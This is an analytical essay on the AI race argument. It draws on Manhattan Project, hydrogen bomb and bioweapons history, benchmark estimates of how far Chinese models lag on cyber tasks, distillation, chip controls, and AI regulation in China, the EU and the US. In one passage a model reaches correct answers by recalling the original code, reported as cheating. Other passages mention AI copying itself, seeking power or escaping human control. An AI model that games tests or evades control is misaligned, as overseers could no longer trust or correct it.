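George's rival will take the job whatever George thinks, but AI developers watch one another. Three companies might each be willing to stop if the other two did, but each expect the others to continue. All three then continue, and each prediction comes true partly because the other companies made the same one. Liu Shengyu stayed at DeepSeek because other companies would carry on without him, and employees at those companies can give DeepSeek as their own reason for staying.

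*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes the same loop between countries. American companies tell Washington that the leader in AI may gain an irreversible advantage. Chinese leaders can read this too, and if they believe it, they have a strong reason to catch up or to disrupt the supply of chips. Either response would confirm American fears. Werner also thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but objects to rhetoric that makes the danger worse. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, years before most of the speeches Werner criticizes.

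Reassurance would help only if both sides prefer restraint. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing unless somebody can enforce it. But suppose a country racing alone might lose control of its own system, which lowers its score from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Each country now does better by holding back if the other does too, but it should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore still race because of fairly ordinary distrust.

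A developer that uses this argument can at least test it by publicly offering to stop if named rivals also stop, under inspection. If the rivals refuse, the developer has better evidence that they would build anyway. If it never makes the offer, it is only guessing that they would, and they may be assuming the same about it.

If most developers agreed to hold back and one kept building because its share was too small to spoil the result, Glover would ask whether this burdened the others. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) suggests that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. The AI case is closer to the car, since a company that keeps building puts pressure on the others to follow.

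### The German bomb

The same reasoning has shaped decisions about weapons, and historians now know much of what the feared rivals were doing. Many scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, feared that Germany would get one first. This fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined to help build a deterrent, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history.

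By 1944 Rotblat had doubts, because the Americans were taking so long that the Germans seemed unlikely to finish a bomb before the war ended. Still, as he said in an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, and he went on working. Germany had in fact given up long before. When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in November that intelligence showed no German bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave at once, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

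Many others had joined for the same reason, but they stayed. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the reason they gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. There was also another rival, the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered the project's director, General Leslie Groves, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

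Rotblat's departure had almost none of the side effects that Glover hoped for, because his colleagues never heard that he had left on principle. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where the scientists were designing the bomb, insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

This case is a reason not to rely on an old forecast about a rival. The forecast was wrong for much of the war, and most of the scientists carried on after they had reason to know it. They may still have been right to start, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was worth guarding against. AI developers have far better information, because Chinese companies sell their models and anyone can test them. It is clear that these companies have not abandoned the work, as Germany had. The closer parallel is that the rival can change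 while the work continues. In 2015 Altman worried about Google, and by 2024 he was warning about authoritarian governments.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", which might be a thousand times more powerful. On October 30 the General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against an all-out effort, even though its members gave a determined program a better than even chance of success within five years.

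Six of the eight members present, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke it. The majority wrote that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build it, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as a Super in a reprisal. Their advice could therefore be right even if the Soviet Union built a Super.

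Early in 1950, President Truman rejected the committee's advice not to build the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the bomb's supporters had argued that Soviet success was only a matter of time and that restraint would make the United States a second-class power. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device on November 1, 1952. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953, and a true superbomb in November 1955. This took them six years, though the committee's majority had thought it far from certain that they would manage it within ten.

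The Soviet effort began before the American debate. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes a government order of June 10, 1948, telling the main weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. American restraint sixteen months later would have come too late to prevent that order. But the order was a response to American work. The spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over a detailed account of American designs that March, and Soviet leaders read it as a sign of possible major American advances. Only a few Soviet physicists were working on the problem then, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, and nobody knew whether such a bomb was possible.

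York estimated how American restraint would have affected the country's security if the Soviets had ignored it. In his worst plausible case, they still tested a superbomb in November 1955, and the United States, alarmed by the Soviet test of August 1953, tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956. He thought the Soviets would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because in reality they learned from the 1952 American test that a much better design existed, and may have found clues to it in the fallout. York concluded that American security would have been adequate in either case, because the United States would have had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton one for special uses.

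If York is right, "they will build it anyway" was true but a poor reason to hurry. Restraint would probably have gained about two years. That might have delayed the decision until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York considered them more interested in arms control than their predecessors, though he thought a ban had much less than an even chance of succeeding. His dates are informed guesses about events that never happened, and he had less information about the Soviet program than Goncharov did twenty years later.

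AI has no obvious equivalent of the atomic stockpile. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities may not need a bigger bomb, but a year-old AI system might be a poor defense against a new one that finds more software vulnerabilities. Restraint would also mean giving up more today, because people already use AI in medicine, science and business, while the committee knew of no nonmilitary use for the Super.

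### Biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, 25 years of American work were just then producing results. The United States added toxins to the ban in February 1970 and destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, though it continued research on defenses.

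The Soviet government instead decided, at some point between 1969 and 1971, to expand its own biological weapons program (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). From about 1972, Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons, partly through a civilian organization called Biopreparat. This violated the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after ordering an end to the program.

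Here the careful country abstained and its rival, the Soviet Union, went ahead, as supporters of building first would predict. But the Soviet reasons were partly domestic. Besides perceived foreign threats, Zilinskas points to the way the Soviet military acquired weapons, and to biologists who were behind the West and used military needs to get support for genetic engineering. He had to rely on interviews, memoirs and press investigations because the Soviet documents remain secret.

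Soviet leaders may not even have believed that the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that double agents had fed the Soviets false information about a secret American program, and that Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973, at about the time the information arrived. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a rival would respond to restraint it could verify.

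The biological weapons case is better evidence that a country can abstain safely while a rival builds. The United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it did not rebuild its biological arsenal even after Yeltsin admitted the Soviet program had existed. Matching the Soviets would also have made accidents more likely. In 1937 a scientist at a Soviet military institute unknowingly infected himself with plague during vaccine research, then traveled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died.

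Nixon had less to lose by renouncing biological weapons than a government would by giving up frontier AI. The weapons were unpredictable, which was one of the official reasons for his decision, and no large civilian industry depended on them. He could also stop the work nationwide, whereas an AI company that abstains leaves its domestic competitors free to continue. But a secret frontier AI project would need tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of catching a violation, at least until developers could build equally dangerous systems with much less hardware.

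## How far behind Chinese developers are, and how much they rely on American work

Outsiders can partly check the first premise, that others will build frontier AI anyway, by testing Chinese models. It is harder to find out how close Chinese developers would be to the frontier if no American company were ahead of them.

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival that performs as well on the same tests. If an American model released in February scores 60% and the first Chinese model to match it is released in June, the lag is four months. The figure depends on which tests researchers use and how much computing they allow each model. It also describes past progress, so a company that matches February's leader in June may not match June's leader by October.

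### AISI's tests of hacking skills

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published a measurement of the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

They used 70 tasks, each covering a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking its cryptography. Eighteen require only a technical background, 25 suit people with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit people with three to ten, and 8 are for experts with more. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months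 older.

The researchers also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

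AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The Chinese models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the Chinese models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though more runs don't help with a step the model never gets past.

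AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the longer lag on the networks as weaker evidence. A model may stall because it can't break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and the scores don't show which. Nobody defends the simulated networks. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

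The study also covers only hacking, and its evidence that the lag has narrowed comes from two new models. Both performed as well as models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI said it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### Why Kimi K3 looked close on one test and far behind on another

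Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China. Moonshot also published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026).

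A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a much less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

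The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage it completes toward a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models produced full exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none.

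The institutes called these results preliminary because the way they had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models.

Part of the contrast comes from the length of the tasks. Suppose one model completes each step of a 32-step attack 98% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. They look almost equal on any single step, but the better one finishes the whole attack about 52% of the time and the other only about 19%. Such small differences matter less when building a web page, where a small mistake doesn't usually ruin the rest of the page.

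Easy tests also make models look alike. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's R1, by then ten months old, scored 87.5%, so the test barely separated old models from new ones. On Cybench, a hacking test with more room to improve, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

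A developer can also choose tests that suit its model, and may have trained it more for some skills than others. So a leaderboard can correctly rank Kimi K3 first at building web pages and still be a poor guide to how close Moonshot was to the frontier overall.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how far behind a model is by checking how long ago the best models passed the score that model has just reached. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only hacking. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with American models in several fields.

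Some widely reported figures compare scores but not dates. Caixin Global (2026) took one from Stanford University's AI Index Report, and The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* took another from Bloomberg Intelligence, which used the LiveBench benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November.

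| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on many tests, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and American models in several fields | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) and closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
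| Caixin Global | Scores of the top Chinese and American models, April 2026 | 2.7% |
| The Straits Times | Scores on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |

The estimates in months agree fairly well and are close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months for December 2026. The gaps in test scores range from 3% to more than 25%. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

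Converting a score gap into months can mislead even when the rate of progress is known. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by 8 points, which would take nearly seven months at that rate, but Epoch measured a lag of only four months, probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The scores are also very uncertain. Kimi K2.6's true score could be anywhere from 148 to 159, a range that includes most of the leading models of the previous eight months.

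Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models has changed little. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put it slightly above the three months Epoch had found in October 2025, while AISI found a shrinking lag in hacking over much the same period. These numbers show no clear overall trend, but they do show that Chinese companies are months behind, not years, so the premise that capable rivals exist is right.

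### GLM-5.3 and the tests of autumn 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, weeks after the poor results for Kimi K3. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and counted 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is too small to show which model is better. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

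Mythos Preview was about four months old by then. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic had expected its abilities to spread (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026 post), and Anthropic had restricted access to it partly to give defenders a head start. On this test, an open-weight model had made the same jump that AISI had declined to extrapolate in July.

Later tests gave mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American models,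 a shorter lag than Barry found for the same model in the same field. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Models can also score well by recalling their training data. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code. Recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too, so it may not inflate Chinese models' scores in particular, but it makes estimates of the lag less certain when they rely on tests that use well-known code.

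### Published research and proof that something works

Chinese developers could have reached this level largely on their own, or by following methods that American companies had already worked out. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too.

American developers share much of their work openly. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

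A product can show competitors that an approach works even when its maker keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it was worth a large investment. OpenAI didn't disclose its methods, but the release showed that it was, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage after they learned from the 1952 American test that a better hydrogen bomb was possible.

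The timing suggests that R1 depended on o1, but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning, since four months is a short time to develop a reasoning model from scratch. R1 also scored below the full version of o1 on Epoch's index, so knowing that such a model was possible did not let DeepSeek match it immediately.

Knowledge also flows to the United States. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. American progress therefore relies on Chinese talent, and China, with so many capable researchers, could probably build frontier AI by itself, given time and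 chips.

### Distillation and theft

The fiercest dispute is about distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They add that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence, because V3 could have learned to do both from the many ChatGPT outputs on the web.

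The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Fable 5. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the model's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so data copied from Claude would include plenty of general coding but few exploits. Alternatively, Moonshot may have cared less about hacking. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had almost certainly begun pre-training before Fable 5 was released, and Fable 5 could have shaped only the later stages of training.

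Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and attributes all of the gains to more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and artificial practice environments, eWeek reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is the company's own account, and American outputs could still have gone into the base model or the practice tasks. But Z.ai would have had trouble copying GLM-5.3's cybersecurity skills, because Mythos Preview is restricted and Anthropic's public models are filtered. GLM-5.3 is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese developers can make large gains without copying answers.

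Anthropic announced stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and companies now hide more of their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. DeepSeek is already struggling with this, according to a report in The Information cited by Tom's Hardware. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the defenses were the reason, because Washington tightened access to chips at about the same time.

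A rival that stole a model's weights would gain far more than it could through distillation, because it could run the leader's model the same day. Arbel and Tokson think this is a serious risk, because AI companies keep their models in networked data centers that are easier to break into than government vaults. They mention at least one known breach of a major AI company in which someone took proprietary data, but no case in which a Chinese developer obtained the weights of a frontier model. The steady lag of several months is mild evidence that none has, at least for the models that Chinese companies release, but a government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

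### American chips and export controls

Ideas are easy to copy, but a developer needs chips to use them. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He also cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told China's leaders to "face up to the gap" in key technologies.

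The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware lists about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when it runs a model. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that power can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks. Post-training isn't an easy way around the shortage either, because it also needs a lot of computing. Qian quotes an estimate that post-training will account for 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

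It is harder to judge whether the controls have worked. Four years after they began, Chinese developers' lag is about as long as Epoch's average since 2023. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, thinks Chinese progress raises doubts about the controls, because researchers have learned to get more out of domestic hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, so the controls may also be helping Huawei find customers.

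Chhabra would reply that the lag should be compared with what it would have been if China had bought all the chips it wanted. Nobody can observe that, but a steady lag while Chinese companies were short of chips is compatible with the export controls having worked. The controls also didn't cut off all access to American chips. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips, and Chinese companies could rent American chips in other Asian countries.

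The United States has recently moved to stop those rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centers, that the region now has spare capacity, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, counting both the chip rules and the new defenses against distillation. If that proves right, tighter enforcement will have given American developers a few months, which is useful but well short of the 12 to 24 Anthropic hopes for.

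### How leaders speed up their followers

If Chinese developers learn from American ones, when they reach a given capability depends partly on when American companies reach it. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues for pacing but says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects will pull ahead. He assumes that the Chinese projects would move at the same speed whatever American companies did.

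Suppose instead that American developers will reach some ability in month 0 and Chinese developers will follow in month 7, but that the Chinese developers would need until month 14 if they worked alone. These figures are roughly ChinaTalk's estimates of the lag with and without American models to follow. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will reach it either seven months after them or in month 14, whichever comes sooner.

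| American slowdown | Americans arrive | Chinese arrive | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 10 | 7 months |
| 7 months | Month 7 | Month 14 | 7 months |
| 10 months | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 months |
| 14 months | Month 14 | Month 14 | None |

In this example, a seven-month slowdown leaves the American lead intact and gives everyone seven more months to prepare, whereas by Amodei's rule it would use up the whole lead. Likewise, an American company that reaches a dangerous ability three months early because it fears China may bring the Chinese version forward by three months too. Its leaders could then cite the Chinese model as proof that somebody would have built it anyway.

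Some of the example's assumptions favor a slowdown. It assumes that all American developers slow down together. If only one did, Chinese developers could follow the others. It also assumes that Chinese companies would keep working alone at a fixed pace, but an American pause might attract money and researchers to them. ChinaTalk's longer figure is an estimate of something that hasn't happened, and GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers need less help in some fields than that figure implies. If Chinese developers could reach the same ability alone by month 9, American developers could slow down by only two months before the American lead began to shrink.

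## Whether AI developers in democracies are under stronger public control

The third premise of the case for building first is that developers in democracies are more careful than their rivals, or easier to regulate. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the claim about regulation, arguing that democracies can combine innovation with independent oversight, public accountability and elections that let people change course. People who favor an American lead often more bluntly call Chinese developers "less regulated".

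A government can regulate AI in several ways. It can limit what a model may say, for example by banning criticism of the ruling party. It can make developers guard against catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. It can also order a company to withdraw a model or supply one to the army. A company may be strictly regulated in one of these ways and hardly at all in another, so whether China or the democracies regulate AI more strictly depends on the kind of regulation.

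### What a model may say

China has by far the most detailed rules on what models may generate. Its interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, developers must in practice keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' output. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

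This filing process uses a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in effect since November 2025. It requires a company to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse plainly extreme questions but answer all the others, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

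A model can therefore pass even if one sampled answer in ten breaks the rules. That may be tolerable for defamation, but it would be a poor limit for instructions on making a weapon. The standard was not written mainly with weapons in mind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated an earlier version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). CSET noted that the draft covered some cybersecurity concerns but focused on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

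Other Chinese rules resemble ordinary consumer protection. Since September 1, 2025, a mandatory standard has required labels on AI-generated content, including visible marks and data hidden in the file, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). A regulation on AI companions, issued in April 2026, bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

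How strictly officials apply these rules is less clear. The safety standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies must get through filing to launch a public service. They reportedly pay specialists 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with each filing, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. CSET doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. One requires developers to get people's consent before training on their personal information, which would be very difficult for data collected from millions of websites.

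China's political rules affect its models, including those that foreigners download. According to War on the Rocks, DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss June 4, 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, and repeat the government's position on Taiwan.

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a political test like this. The First Amendment limits what American officials can order a company's model to say, though the government has more freedom as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI" in the systems that federal agencies buy. Chinese developers are therefore regulated at least as strictly on what their models may say. But few people who worry about weapons or loss of control would want the rest of the world to copy China's rules on this.

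### Catastrophic risk in American and European law

The European Union has the broadest binding law on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, summarize their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer of such a model must also test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

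The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties under the Act began. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, but not the main duties for general-purpose models.

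States have done most of the lawmaking on AI in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

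New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. A rich company could treat California's fine as a minor cost, although a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general might worry it more.

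California lets each developer decide most of what goes in its safety plan. The state can punish a developer for breaking its published commitments, but a developer can limit that risk by committing to little. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

Federal law adds little public control over AI developers. OpenAI describes developers' work with CAISI as a voluntary partnership. It wants Congress to require testing before the most capable models are released, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Amodei, by contrast, asked in June for the government to have the power to block a release.

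### The fight over state laws

The federal government may override some of the state laws that now bind American AI developers. In 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's AI legislation would stay in force unless a judge or Congress decided otherwise.

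OpenAI proposes a different kind of federal override. It wants Congress to apply nationwide the requirements shared by the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, and to add annual independent audits. Congress would then bar the states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states try out the rules before the federal government adopts them.

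These two kinds of override would have nearly opposite effects on the case for building first. Barring state laws without replacing them would leave the world's leading developers with few binding duties on catastrophic risk outside Europe. OpenAI's version would extend those duties to developers in every state and strengthen them somewhat. But it would stop California from going further if Congress proved too slow or too friendly to the industry.

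### What China has done about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". An official safety framework had included this risk since September 2024. The framework does not rule out future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

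The revised framework of September 2025 added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and dealt with the spread of open models. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it is not binding, though it may preview later standards and regulations. In September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published a third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee warned that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the third version's contents as recommendations.

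The rules that come closest to being binding cover agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A policy issued in May 2026 by the CAC and two other government bodies names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents.

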